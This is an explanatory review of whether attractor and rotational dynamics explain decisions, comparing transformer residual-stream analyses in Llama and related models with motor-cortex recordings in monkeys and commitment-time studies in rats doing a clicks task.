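In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) use the way prompts group together as evidence for attractors. They gave 28 questions about four fictional worlds, including Harry Potter and Star Wars, to Llama 3.1 8B. By layer 24, questions about the same world had similar states even when they shared almost no keywords. Programming languages formed such groups at layer 19 and natural languages at layer 27.

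Chytas and Singh suggest that the layers act as *contractive* maps, which bring any two states closer together. A contractive map that repeats forever sends every state to a single fixed point. To test the idea, they fitted one map of the form

φ(V) = MV + t

to each topic, so that applying it several times would carry the prompts' initial states to their states at the later layer. But they required M to be contractive in advance. Any map they could have found this way has an attractor, so the fit can show that the description is workable but not that Llama's layers contract.

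Grouping doesn't require contraction either. Take two states, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0. If a layer detects the same topic in both and adds (0, 0, 10) to each, their similarity rises to 0.99, but the distance between them stays at 1.41. Part of Chytas and Singh's evidence uses cosine similarity, which doesn't distinguish this shift from real convergence. The groups also form at particular layers and the states then keep changing, whereas a state that has reached an attractor should remain there.

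The practical results are stronger than the theory. Averaging the states of toxic texts at layer 16 gave one vector, and subtracting it during generation lowered a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7. This shows that the average carries information the model uses. But the subtraction would work equally well if the average were a useful direction and not an attractor, because the method pushes the state at every token and doesn't test whether the state returns on its own.

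### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

Better evidence for something like basins comes from Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's state in the first prompt with a mixture,

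A + α(B − A),

where A and B are the two prompts' states and α runs from 0 to 1. They then measured how far the final state had moved from where it ends without the change, as a share of the distance at α = 1.

If the layers treated all states alike, the curve would be a straight line. For pairs like this one, it was flat at first, jumped sharply and was flat again. States in the first flat stretch ended up close to the first prompt's final state, and those in the second ended up close to the second prompt's. When the two prompts were "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of" followed by "mist" or "dust", the curve was nearly straight. Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both states lie in one region.

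In 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, the jumps became sharper as models got larger and as training progressed. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign along the way, so the jump isn't a single switch flipping inside the network. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

Neither explanation for Llama's recovery can produce these curves by itself. Multiplying every difference by the same factor would leave a straight line straight. In the pairs that differ only in the last word, the earlier tokens are identical, so they favour neither side. Attention may still contribute to the switch, because the information it brings from earlier tokens to the last one depends on the last token's state.

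The double well gives curves of the same shape. In the table above, a state that started at −0.2 had reached only −0.61 after three steps, while one that started at 0.4 had reached 0.92. With more steps, all negative starts end at −1 and all positive ones at +1, so the transition sharpens. In Qwen2-1.5B, mixing the states after layer 7 instead of layer 1 gave a smoother jump, as a double well would with fewer steps left. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar switch when they mixed two countries in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

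These regions still aren't attractors in the strict sense. Janiak and colleagues compared final states, so the experiment doesn't show whether a displaced state rejoined its old path or took another one to a similar output. The regions also separate different next words in general, so they don't show that "left" and "right" have separate basins when a model counts clicks.

### What clustering theory assumes

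Mathematicians have proved that simplified transformers do have attractors. Altafini (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers*, studies tokens that follow

x_i(next) = normalize(x_i + ηV Σ_j A_ij x_j).

A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, V is a learned matrix, and η sets the step size. Normalizing gives every vector a length of 1. Under certain conditions on V, the main attractor is *consensus*, in which all tokens become the same vector. That vector points along the direction V stretches by the largest positive factor, or opposite to it. Tokens can also settle into two groups at opposite points, but in Altafini's simulations the basins of these states were so small that slightly larger disturbances led to consensus.

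A language model that reached consensus would work very badly, because every token would have the same vector and almost nothing about the prompt would remain. Reaching this attractor is therefore closer to losing information than to making a decision.

The theorem describes a simplified transformer with no MLPs, in which every layer has the same weights, every token can attend to all the others, and the number of layers goes to infinity. Altafini therefore also tested the learned weights of ALBERT, an unusual transformer whose 24 layers share one set of weights. With the MLPs removed and ten tokens per run, the tokens quickly moved toward one another. They hadn't fully aligned with the predicted direction after 24 layers, so the model stopped before reaching the attractor even in this favourable case.

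Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, show that many separate clusters can also be stable. In their model, each token moves 30% of the way toward a weighted average of the others, with weights that grow exponentially with similarity. The weights can differ enormously in 4,096 dimensions with a sharpness setting of β = 1. If cosine similarity is 0.5 higher within a cluster than between clusters, a token in the same cluster gets e³² (about 80 trillion) times the weight of a token in another cluster, so the clusters barely affect each other.

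These clusters have basins, since the tokens of a large cluster come back together after small random disturbances. Larger disturbances break the cluster into many small ones. Whether it breaks depends on βε², where β is the sharpness of attention and ε is the size of the disturbance, so sharper attention makes a cluster easier to break. With finitely many tokens, the clusters eventually merge, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the sharpness and with the square root of the number of tokens.

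This picture is more promising for decisions, because the starting state determines where the tokens end up. But Gao and colleagues' model has no learned matrices or MLPs, and their main simulation ran for 4,096 steps, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. The theory shows what repeated attention can do, but we can't use it to predict which clusters, if any, a trained model forms in a single pass.

### Measuring contraction over a few dozen layers

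Since a transformer stops after its last layer, researchers can ask a more modest question: which disturbances shrink by the time it stops? For small disturbances, the Jacobian of the final state with respect to an earlier one gives the answer:

J = ∂h_L / ∂h_l.

A small change δ after layer l changes the final state by about Jδ. The *singular values* of J are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes along a set of perpendicular directions. If two of them are 0.2 and 3, a change of length 0.01 along the first direction changes the final state by about 0.002, and a change of the same length along the second changes it by about 0.03.

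This measure removes part of the ambiguity in the displacement experiment. Anything that attention adds equally in both runs cancels out of the difference, so it can't be mistaken for a shrinking disturbance. The measure still has to be corrected for growth in the length of the state. If the state becomes ten times as long between the two layers, factors of 0.2 and 3 become 0.02 and 0.3 relative to its length. Both disturbances then affect a component that responds only to direction less than before, although the second has tripled in absolute size.

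Singular values are also more suitable here than the eigenvalues used for fixed points, because eigenvalues describe what happens when the same rule repeats for a long time. Suppose a rule halves both coordinates of a disturbance and then adds four times the old second coordinate to the first. Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), then (4, 0.25), then (3, 0.125), so a network that stopped after three steps would have about tripled the disturbance. The models of mouse frontal cortex show the same transient growth.

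The Jacobian should show disturbances toward the other prompt shrinking on the flat parts of Janiak and colleagues' curves and growing at the jump. A measurement on a flat part doesn't show how far away the jump is, so finding the edge of a region takes larger displacements.

Contraction also has to occur in the directions that separate the possible answers. About seven directions still matter at the end of Llama 3.1 8B. If one of them separates "left" from "right", a late change in the evidence can still alter the answer, however strongly the other directions contract.

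### Models that repeat one block

Fixed points are well defined again in models that apply one block of layers over and over. Geiping and colleagues trained a large language model of this kind in 2025. It starts from a random state s₀ and repeats

s_(k+1) = R(s_k, e),

where e represents the prompt and stays the same in every round. At a fixed point, R(s, e) = s. It attracts nearby states if all eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian there have a size below 1, which is the test Altafini uses. (The limit is 1 here and not 0 because each round produces a new state instead of a velocity.)

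A system that settles at a fixed point may have only one attractor for a given input, or more than one. With R = 0.5s + e and e = 1, a start at 0 gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, a start at 10 gives 6, 4 and 3, and both approach 2. With e = −1, every start leads to −2. The prompt alone determines the answer here, and the repetitions only compute it. The double well, by contrast, has two attractors for the same input, so the starting state or noise can determine which one the system reaches, as in Wang's network.

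An experimenter can easily test this in a model with a random starting state by running the same prompt from many starting states and checking whether they all end in the same place. Geiping and colleagues found that the state approached a fixed point for many tokens, while for others it circled in an orbit or kept drifting in one direction. Different random starts of the same prompt showed the same kind of behaviour. This better fits the first picture, in which the prompt determines where the state goes.

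Orbits are a problem for any readout that waits for the state to settle. If R = e − s and e = 1, a state that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 1. A readout with its criterion at 0.5 changes its answer every round, so the final answer depends on whether the number of rounds is odd or even.

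## Are the rotations found in brains and in transformers evidence of a mechanism?

Some neuroscientists see rotation in the state of a neural population as a clue to how the brain produces movement, and researchers have since reported rotations and oscillations in language models. The main difficulty in both fields is that ordinary signals can trace circles even when nothing in the system rotates.

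### How jPCA finds a rotation

In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues recorded neurons in the motor and premotor cortex of four monkeys. A monkey saw a target, waited for a go cue and then reached for it, either in a straight line or around barriers. Each kind of reach was one *condition*, and the data sets had 27 to 108 conditions. To look for rotations, Churchland and colleagues developed a method called *jPCA*:

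1. Average each neuron's firing rate over all trials of the same condition.
2. At each moment, subtract the neuron's average across conditions. What remains is the way each reach differs from a typical one.
3. Keep only the six directions in state space along which the data vary most (the PCA step).
4. Take the change from one state to the next, 10 milliseconds later, as dX/dt. Find the matrix M that best predicts it in dX/dt = MX, allowing only *skew-symmetric* matrices.
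5. Fit M again without this restriction, and compare how well the two versions predict dX/dt.
6. Plot the states in the plane where the skew-symmetric M turns them fastest.

A matrix is skew-symmetric if swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. In two dimensions, the rule then has to be

dx/dt = −ωy, dy/dt = ωx.

At the point (2, 0), for example, the velocity is (0, 2ω), at right angles to the line from the origin. The state therefore stays at the same distance from the origin and circles it at ω radians per second. An unrestricted matrix can also stretch or shrink the state. If the restricted fit explains 60% of the variance in dX/dt and the unrestricted one 75%, the ratio is 0.8, so pure rotation accounts for four fifths of the variance that a linear fit can explain.

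In the monkeys' data, the restricted fit was nearly as good as the unrestricted one. During the 200 milliseconds analyzed, the state turned in the same direction in every condition, even for reaches in opposite directions. The plane with the fastest rotation accounted for 28% of the variance on average. The rotation lasted only one to one and a half turns.

### What the rotations suggested about reaching

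According to an older view, each neuron in motor cortex represents some property of the movement, such as the velocity of the hand. Churchland and colleagues simulated neurons of this kind and found no consistent rotations. The monkeys' muscle activity did not rotate either. But the sum of two rotations of fixed frequency, one fast and one slow, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. In this model, the state just before the movement sets the size and starting angle of each rotation, which then runs by itself.

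One result is particularly hard to explain on the older view that neurons simply follow the hand. Two monkeys had to reach quickly or slowly depending on the target's colour. If neurons simply followed the hand, their activity should have unfolded faster during fast reaches. Instead, the rotation was larger but slightly slower, at 8.8 radians per second compared with 9.8 for slow reaches in one monkey.

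These findings concern how the brain produces a movement more than how it chooses one. The analysis begins as the monkey goes from preparing to moving, after it has seen where to reach. All the reaches share the same rotation, so the rotation alone can't distinguish a leftward reach from a rightward one, and that information is in the starting state.

### Circles from neurons that fire in sequence

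Suppose neuron 1 fires during the first two moments of a movement and neuron 2 during the second and third. Their joint state goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), which is a loop. This can happen without the neurons influencing each other, even if they are in different animals.

Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, showed that such delays can make jPCA's results misleading. They simulated 200 neurons that represented hand velocity, as in the older view, but varied the delay between neural activity and movement across neurons, with a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds. Earlier recordings had shown about the same spread in real neurons, but Churchland and colleagues had left it out of their simulation. With the delays, jPCA found strong rotations. The ratio of the two fits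 was 0.79, compared with 0.77 for a sample of the monkey data.

jPCA alone can't distinguish the two accounts, so Michaels and colleagues devised a stricter control. For each neuron separately, they randomly reassign the recorded time courses to different reaches, then keep swapping them until the covariances between neurons are at least 95% similar to the originals. The altered data keep each neuron's delay and, approximately, its relations with the other neurons, but not the original pattern across reaches. If the rotation depends only on delays, it should still appear in the altered data.

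In the simulated velocity neurons, 71% of the altered data sets rotated at least as strongly as the original. In the monkey data, fewer than one in a thousand did. The monkey rotations therefore depend on how the whole population differs from one reach to another, as they would under a shared dynamical rule. The control needs more than about 30 neurons and 8 conditions to work, and it can miss a real rotation if every condition starts at the same angle.

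Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation* that the rotations mostly illustrate the order in which neurons reach their peak firing, which could have many causes. They sorted 218 neurons from the original study by when each fired most and found that roughly the same order held across reaches. When they shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, the paths of the first three principal components were still clearly curved.

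But jPCA with its standard settings did not find circles in the shuffled data. The circles appeared only when Lebedev and colleagues either did not subtract the average across conditions or delayed all activity by 100 milliseconds in half of the conditions. They blame a numerical weakness in jPCA. However, the subtraction is meant to remove a sequence that all reaches share, and delaying half of the reaches makes that sequence differ between conditions, so the subtraction no longer fully removes it.

 

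The test shows that small timing differences between conditions can create false rotations, but it doesn't show that the original rotations arose this way.

*Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* (Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev, 2024) examined 59 recordings from several brain areas. In all of them, activity passed through the sorted neurons like a travelling wave. The paper proves that such a wave is enough to make the state rotate within one condition, but not to make all conditions rotate together, which also depends on how the conditions differ. The wave and the dynamical rule aren't necessarily competing explanations, since connections between neurons could produce the wave.

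### Where rotations are absent, and what may drive them

Clear rotations do not appear in every recording from motor cortex, which suggests that they are not an automatic product of the method. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* (2020), Suresh and colleagues applied jPCA to recordings of both reaching and grasping. Single neurons had varied responses in both, but the population rotated clearly during reaching and only weakly or not at all during grasping. Kuzmina and colleagues, using a different measure, found moderate rotations in two recordings of grasping, so the contrast may depend partly on the measure used.

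Even if a rotation is real, finding it doesn't show where it originates. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reports rotations in somatosensory cortex, which receives signals from the moving arm, and in measurements of the movement itself. Motor cortex could therefore be one part of a loop that runs through the body, although Churchland and colleagues point out that the rotation begins before the hand moves.

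*Continuous input drives motor cortical dynamics during reaching* (Schwartz, Mao and Hasse, 2026) challenges the idea that motor cortex runs by itself once a reach begins. The researchers built networks that combined artificial connections with recorded firing rates. In these networks, changing input from outside motor cortex accounted for the shifts in population activity during a reach, and internal processing did not. This makes continuous input a plausible cause, but a model that reproduces the recordings can't establish that the brain works the same way. In the terms used for the rat's clicks, the dispute is about how much of the movement through state space is autonomous and how much is input-driven. A good fit of dX/dt = MX doesn't settle it, because regular input can also make the state rotate.

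Averaging over trials raises another doubt, since the average could rotate smoothly even if single trials don't. *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for single trials that searches for the plane in which the state turns most consistently in one direction, even if that plane holds little of the variance. For one kind of reach in a monkey, the average rotation in the plane it found was 0.89 times its standard deviation across trials, compared with 0.05 in the plane jPCA found from the same single trials.

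Because the method looks for rotation, finding some isn't surprising. The stronger evidence comes from behaviour. Chen and colleagues imaged activity across the cortex of 25 mice and found a plane in which the activity rotated while the animals were resting. This plane held only 0.6% of the variance. The mice also learned to pull a lever when they heard a tone, which came at unpredictable times. The position of the state in the plane at the start of the tone predicted whether the mouse would respond, and did so better than its position in the planes from PCA and jPCA and in almost all of 2,000 random planes. This links a rotation to whether an animal acts, but not to which of two options it chooses. The link is also only a correlation, because nobody moved the state to a different point on its cycle.

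### Ten turns in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts report rotations in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the 4,096 units of the residual stream, they plotted the unit's value against its gradient, or how fast the value changed from one half-layer to the next. They then added up the changes in direction along the resulting path. Over 64 half-layers, the paths made 10.74 turns on average, compared with about zero when the order of the layers was shuffled. They say the paths resemble *unstable periodic orbits*, closed loops that a system follows only until a small disturbance pushes it away.

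However, any value that rises and falls will circle in such a plot. In this example, the gradient is the change to the next value.

| Step | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | +2 |
| 4 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

With the value on the horizontal axis and the gradient on the vertical one, a single bump in the value traces one clockwise loop. The loop must be clockwise because the point moves right when the gradient is positive and left when it is negative. A value that rises and falls repeatedly traces many loops.

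A random walk shows how many turns to expect when nothing rotates. Suppose each half-layer adds an independent random number, drawn from the same bell curve, to a unit's value. If the gradient is half the difference between the next value and the previous one, a common choice in scientific software, the path turns clockwise by an average of √2/8, or about 0.18 turns, per step. A sequence of 64 points has 62 changes of direction, so the expected total is

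62 × √2/8 ≈ 11.0 turns.

Fernando and Guitchounts measured almost exactly this. If the gradient is defined as the change to the next value, as in the table, the random walk makes about 8 turns.

The shuffled data gave a count near zero, which seems to contradict this, but the shuffling method probably explains the result. Fernando and Guitchounts don't say whether they recomputed the gradient after changing the order of the layers. If they did, the path would still have to turn clockwise, and independent random values would make about 15 turns. If each value instead kept its original gradient, the points would jump around with no preferred direction, and clockwise and anticlockwise turns would cancel out. The reported result fits the second procedure. That control breaks the connection between a value and its rate of change, so almost any signal would appear to rotate more than its shuffled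 version.

A fairer control would randomize the updates instead of shuffling the states. For each unit, an experimenter could take the 63 measured updates, reverse the signs of a random half, add them up one by one to form an artificial sequence, and recompute the gradient. The updates would keep their sizes at every depth but lose any coordination between layers. Only a clear difference between Llama's count and the count from the artificial sequences would suggest that the layers produce a rotation. The outward spirals that Fernando and Guitchounts saw aren't such evidence either, because the residual stream and its updates both grow with depth.

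Their measure also differs from jPCA. The two axes of a jPCA plot are different combinations of neurons, so the conditions don't all have to turn the same way. jPCA also tests whether one rule can predict the next change of state in every condition. The plots of Llama's units show one value against its own gradient and don't test any prediction.

To apply jPCA to a transformer, a researcher could treat prompts as conditions and layers as moments, subtract the average over prompts at each layer, and then fit M. The researcher would still need the control from Michaels and colleagues, and it would be safer to fit M to a short stretch of layers, since the rule changes too much over the whole network. A curved path in a PCA plot wouldn't be enough evidence. Kuzmina and colleagues describe a known artefact, the *horseshoe*, that appears when states close together in time are more alike than distant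 ones, and neighbouring layers have this kind of similarity.

### An oscillation between tokens

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports a "universal oscillatory signature" in two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning on problems in law, science, code and mathematics. Anderson took the final-layer state h_t at each token and calculated the step to the next one,

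v_t = h_(t+1) − h_t.

The *coherence* is the average cosine similarity between successive steps, v_t and v_(t+1). It was between −0.40 and −0.42 for every combination of model and subject. Anderson interprets this as a zig-zag in which each step partly reverses the one before, and suggests that attention and the MLPs pull the state in opposite directions.

This oscillation runs along the token axis, so it can't confirm the rotations across Llama's layers. It is also poor evidence about attention and MLPs, because every h_t is the result of a pass through all the layers, and the state is not compared before and after either component.

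The number itself has a simpler explanation. Suppose the states at successive tokens are completely independent, with the same average and the same spread σ² in each coordinate. The two steps are h_(t+1) − h_t and h_(t+2) − h_(t+1). They share the state h_(t+1), which enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign. Their covariance is therefore −σ², while each step has a variance of 2σ², and the correlation is

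−σ² / 2σ² = −0.5.

In thousands of dimensions, the average cosine similarity would be close to this value. Anderson treats 0 as the value for random movement. That is right for a random walk, where each state is the previous one plus an independent step. But a transformer adds updates to the same vector across layers, not across tokens, so there is no reason to expect the final states of successive tokens to form a random walk.

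Real states at neighbouring tokens are unlikely to be fully independent. If r₁ is the correlation between neighbouring states and r₂ the correlation between states two tokens apart, the correlation between successive steps is

(2r₁ − r₂ − 1) / (2(1 − r₁)).

With r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.04, this gives −0.4. These are the correlations of a sequence that doesn't oscillate and whose states become gradually less correlated as they get further apart. The formula falls below −0.5 only when r₂ is larger than r₁, meaning that states two tokens apart are more alike than neighbours, as in a sequence that alternates between two places. At −0.4, neighbours are more alike. So although successive steps point partly in opposite directions, the measured value is evidence against a regular back-and-forth between tokens.

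### Reading a choice from a rotating state

Rotation can still matter for reading decisions because it can mislead a decoder. Suppose the state starts at (1, 0) when an animal is going to choose right and at (−1, 0) when it is going to choose left, and both states rotate half a turn before the response. A decoder trained at the start reads the choice from the first coordinate. After a quarter turn, this coordinate is zero in both cases, so the decoder's output favors neither choice. After half a turn, the decoder gives the wrong choice, even though the animal's choice hasn't changed and the two states have stayed equally far apart.

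The logit lens also uses fixed directions, so it could show a false switch from "left" to "right" for the same reason. If probes trained separately on each layer favour the same answer throughout, the switch is probably false.

In this example, the angle between the two states carries the animal's choice, and it would be just as informative if neither state moved. Rotation isn't necessary for a decision either. Among the recordings that Kuzmina and colleagues compared, those from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys judging moving coloured dots showed no clear rotation shared across conditions, although the monkeys made a choice on every trial.

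## How did neuroscientists find the moment at which an animal makes up its mind?

Attractors and rotations describe how a state moves, but not when a decision happens. In many experiments the animal responds as soon as it has decided, and the experimenter takes the start of the response as the moment of commitment. A rat in the clicks task can't respond early, because it has to keep its nose in a central port for 1.5 seconds. The clicks play for the last 0.2 to 1 second of that period. If the rat makes up its mind halfway through the clicks, its behaviour doesn't have to change, so Luo and colleagues looked for the moment of commitment in the activity of neurons.

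They recorded from 12 rats with probes that picked up an average of 318 neurons per session. The probes covered six connected regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure below the cortex that helps select actions. The analyses used only neurons that fired differently before left and right choices, typically about a tenth of the total.

### Learning a flow from spikes and clicks

The first task was to find F, the rule that turns the present state and the present click into a velocity. Earlier theories each gave F a particular shape, such as a double well or a line attractor. Luo and colleagues wanted the data to determine the shape, so they used a method called *FINDR* (flow field inference from neural data using deep recurrent networks):

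1. Estimate each neuron's baseline, the part of its firing that changes during a trial for reasons unrelated to the decision.
2. Let one neural network, G, read all the spikes and clicks of a trial and propose a path for a state z with only a few dimensions.
3. Turn z into a firing rate for each neuron by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates, adding the baseline and passing the result through a function that keeps rates positive.
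4. Let a second network, F, see only the present z and the present click, and predict the velocity that G proposes.

Training adjusts both networks together so that the firing rates fit the recorded spikes and the two velocities agree. Only G can use spikes from later in the trial, so F has to learn a rule for how the state moves. After training, F can generate new trajectories from clicks alone.

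FINDR doesn't use the rat's choice, but in one representative session, a simple decoder still predicted 89.7% of choices on new trials from the final value of z. Two dimensions were enough to describe the data well.

### Two phases

At first, the clicks caused most of the state's movement. Right and left clicks pushed it in opposite directions, and in silence it barely moved. Once the state had gone far enough to one side, the clicks had little effect, and it moved mainly through its autonomous dynamics, in a direction largely perpendicular to the clicks' push. The average trajectories were nearly straight for about a third of a second and then turned.

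Luo and colleagues found this pattern consistently across 27 sessions. A restricted version of FINDR that could represent only the double well and two kinds of line attractor predicted the neurons' average activity less well than the full version. In all three theories, autonomous dynamics are important from the start because they pull the state back toward a line whenever it strays, but the rats' early trajectories showed no such pull.

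The clicks are the only outside input in FINDR, so if another brain area began sending a steady signal after the decision, its effect would appear as autonomous in FINDR. The second phase is largely independent of the clicks, but it may depend on parts of the brain that nobody recorded.

### A bound that changes the neurons' weights

FINDR describes the flow but doesn't give a commitment time for each trial. To get one, Luo and colleagues built a much simpler model with a single decision variable, z. Like the clicks accumulator with λ = 0, z adds up the evidence and freezes at B or −B.

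The new part is how neurons represent z. Neuron n fires at a rate of

softplus(w_n z + b_n),

where b_n is its baseline and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. Each neuron has two weights. It uses w_EA while evidence is accumulating and switches to w_DC when z reaches a bound. All the neurons switch at the same moment.

The table applies this to the run of clicks from the first section. With B = 3, z reaches the bound at the fifth click. The last three columns give w_n z for three neurons, with each neuron's w_EA and w_DC in brackets.

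| Click | z | Neuron 1 (2, 2) | Neuron 2 (0, 2) | Neuron 3 (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 3 (bound) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Neuron 1's activity tracks the evidence up to the bound and then levels off. Neuron 2's activity changes in a single step, and neuron 3's rises and then drops. Commitment is obvious in the three neurons together, because the population state suddenly turns in a new direction, which is a change of neural mode. It is hard to see in neuron 1 alone, because the fifth click changes that neuron's activity about as much as an ordinary click does.

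Real neurons showed all three patterns. In the 65 sessions with the most reliable fits, 1,116 neurons had weights of similar size before and after commitment, 1,529 had clearly larger weights before it, and 414 had clearly larger weights after it. The same event can therefore produce ramps in some neurons and steps in others. This may explain part of the dispute about parietal cortex, although these recordings come from other brain areas and another species.

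### A commitment time for each trial

Fitting the model sets the bound, the weights and the other parameters, which stay the same for every trial in a session. For each trial, Luo and colleagues calculated the probability that z was at a bound at each moment, given the clicks, the spikes and the rat's choice. The *neurally inferred time of commitment*, or nTc, is the time at which this probability exceeds 0.8. The clicks and choice alone give only a rough estimate of this time, because the noise in the rat's accumulator is unknown. The change in the neurons' weights makes the estimate much more precise.

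The inferred decision times varied widely and weren't tied to the start or end of the clicks. Some came more than a second before the rat moved. In *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025) repeated identical click trains many times and found that the times varied widely even among trials with the same clicks and the same choice, so something inside the animal must account for the variation.

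### Do later clicks still matter?

If the rat has really made up its mind at the inferred time, clicks before that time should affect its choice and clicks after it shouldn't. Luo and colleagues tested this with a *psychophysical kernel*, which measures how much evidence at each moment influences a choice. It comes from a logistic regression:

log(P(right) / P(left)) = c + Σ_k w_k x_k.

The number x_k is the surplus of right clicks over left clicks in time window k, minus the surplus expected from that trial's click rates. Suppose the speakers play 30 right clicks and 10 left clicks per second on average. A window of 0.1 seconds should contain 3 right clicks and 1 left click, a surplus of 2. If it contains 4 right clicks and no left clicks, the surplus is 4 and x_k is +2. With a weight w_k of 0.3, this raises the log odds of choosing right by 0.6, which would turn an even chance into about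 65%. The kernel is the set of weights w_k plotted against time.

The test requires clicks before and after the inferred commitment, so Luo and colleagues used only trials with at least 0.2 seconds of sound on each side of it. That left 9,397 of 55,057 trials, from 115 sessions. When they aligned these trials by commitment time, the weight of the clicks fell abruptly to about zero just after commitment.

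Averaging trials aligned to the start of the sound hides this drop, just as averaging can turn jumps into a ramp. Suppose clicks have a weight of 1 before commitment and 0 after it. If one trial commits after each of five windows, and five more trials never commit, the average weights in the five windows are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The influence of the clicks seems to fade gradually, although in each trial it either stops abruptly or doesn't stop at all.

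Peixoto and colleagues' motion pulses couldn't show whether decisions gradually become less sensitive to new evidence or abruptly stop responding to it at different times on different trials. The rats' kernel favours an abrupt stop, at least for this task. Errors in estimating when the stop occurs would blur a sharp drop in the kernel, so the real drop could be even sharper.

### Could the method create the drop?

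The clicks are random, so the rat's state can't have caused them. This makes the test much stronger than a correlation between two brain signals. But Luo and colleagues used the rat's choice to estimate the commitment time, which could bias the result. If a rat turns right even though the last ten clicks came mostly from the left, an early commitment can account for the choice, so the model's estimate of the commitment time tends to fall before those clicks. Across such trials, late clicks would seem to have no influence even if the rat had listened to the end.

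Bondy and colleagues removed this problem in new recordings from three rats. They estimated each trial's commitment time from the clicks and spikes, without using the rat's choice, and required a probability of at least 0.95 that lasted until the rat moved. The influence of the clicks still ended abruptly when they used times inferred from primary motor cortex, but they couldn't consistently reproduce the result with times from other regions.

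A second problem is that an accumulator with no bound could produce a similar kernel if its total usually favored one side strongly by the inferred time. The kernel shows that ordinary variation in the later clicks no longer changes the choice, but it doesn't show that a long run of clicks from the other side would also fail to change it. In an unbounded accumulator, each later click would still move the neural state as much as before. FINDR provides some evidence against this, because the clicks moved the state less in the second phase.

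The direct test would be to play a strong burst of opposing clicks immediately after the animal commits. The method can't be used to time such a burst, because it uses spikes from the whole trial and so finds the moment of commitment only after the trial ends.

### The other two thirds of the trials

Luo and colleagues found a commitment time in only 34.7% of trials, but rats may commit early more often than that. On some of the remaining trials, the rat was probably still undecided when the sound stopped. On others, it may have committed without the recorded neurons showing it clearly enough to pass the threshold.

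Bondy and colleagues' results suggest that commitments often go undetected. They detected a commitment in 48% of trials from primary motor cortex, but in only 35% from the anterior dorsal striatum and 33% from the dorsomedial frontal cortex. These regions were recorded at the same time, so differences in how often the rats committed can't explain the gap, and the detection rate must depend partly on how clearly each region carries the signal.

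Rats were less accurate on the trials without a detected time, even with evidence of the same strength, and these trials were more common when the evidence was weak. Both patterns fit the model, since noise or weak evidence can keep z away from the bound. But they mean that the kernel test, which covers 17% of all trials, overrepresents easier decisions, so its result may not hold for the hardest ones.

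The model assumes that the bound stays fixed for the whole session and that every neuron switches weights instantly. If the real change took 100 milliseconds, the model would still assign it a single time. In the vast majority of sessions, the two-weight model fitted better than one with a single weight per neuron. This supports the idea that the neurons' weights change, but doesn't show how fast.

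Better evidence comes from neurons that were not used to estimate the commitment time. Bondy and colleagues recorded up to 20 regions at once and trained a separate choice decoder for each. They aligned the trials to the commitment time estimated from primary motor cortex. In nearly all regions, the decoders' accuracy rose until about that time and then levelled off. When the researchers instead aligned the same trials to the start of the movement, accuracy rose steadily without levelling off, because the average mixed trials in which the animal had already decided with trials in which it had not.

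Random fluctuations in the decision variables of different regions also rose and fell together before commitment. Afterwards, these correlations were about a third as strong. The decline began around 250 milliseconds before the inferred time of commitment, so the whole transition may take longer than the switch in the model.

### Bias, preparation and movement

A rat can lean toward one side, or prepare to turn that way, without being committed. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to find when each neuron's activity began to predict the coming movement, which for most neurons was before the first click. The inferred commitment came well after that, so it doesn't mark the start of preparation. It doesn't mark the start of the movement either, because the time between commitment and movement varied widely.

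A growing choice signal doesn't by itself show that an animal has committed. Boyd-Meredith and colleagues found that rats' frontal orienting fields represented the evidence more strongly as the time to act approached, even though the rats' provisional choices could still reverse because the two speakers kept swapping roles.

A state can also affect when an animal responds without affecting what it chooses. In *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics*, Boucher, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied two monkeys in the same kind of checkerboard task that Genkin and colleagues used. The checkerboard's difficulty explained only about 12% of the variation in one monkey's reaction times and 1.5% in the other's. Much of the remaining variation was related to activity in premotor cortex before the checkerboard appeared.

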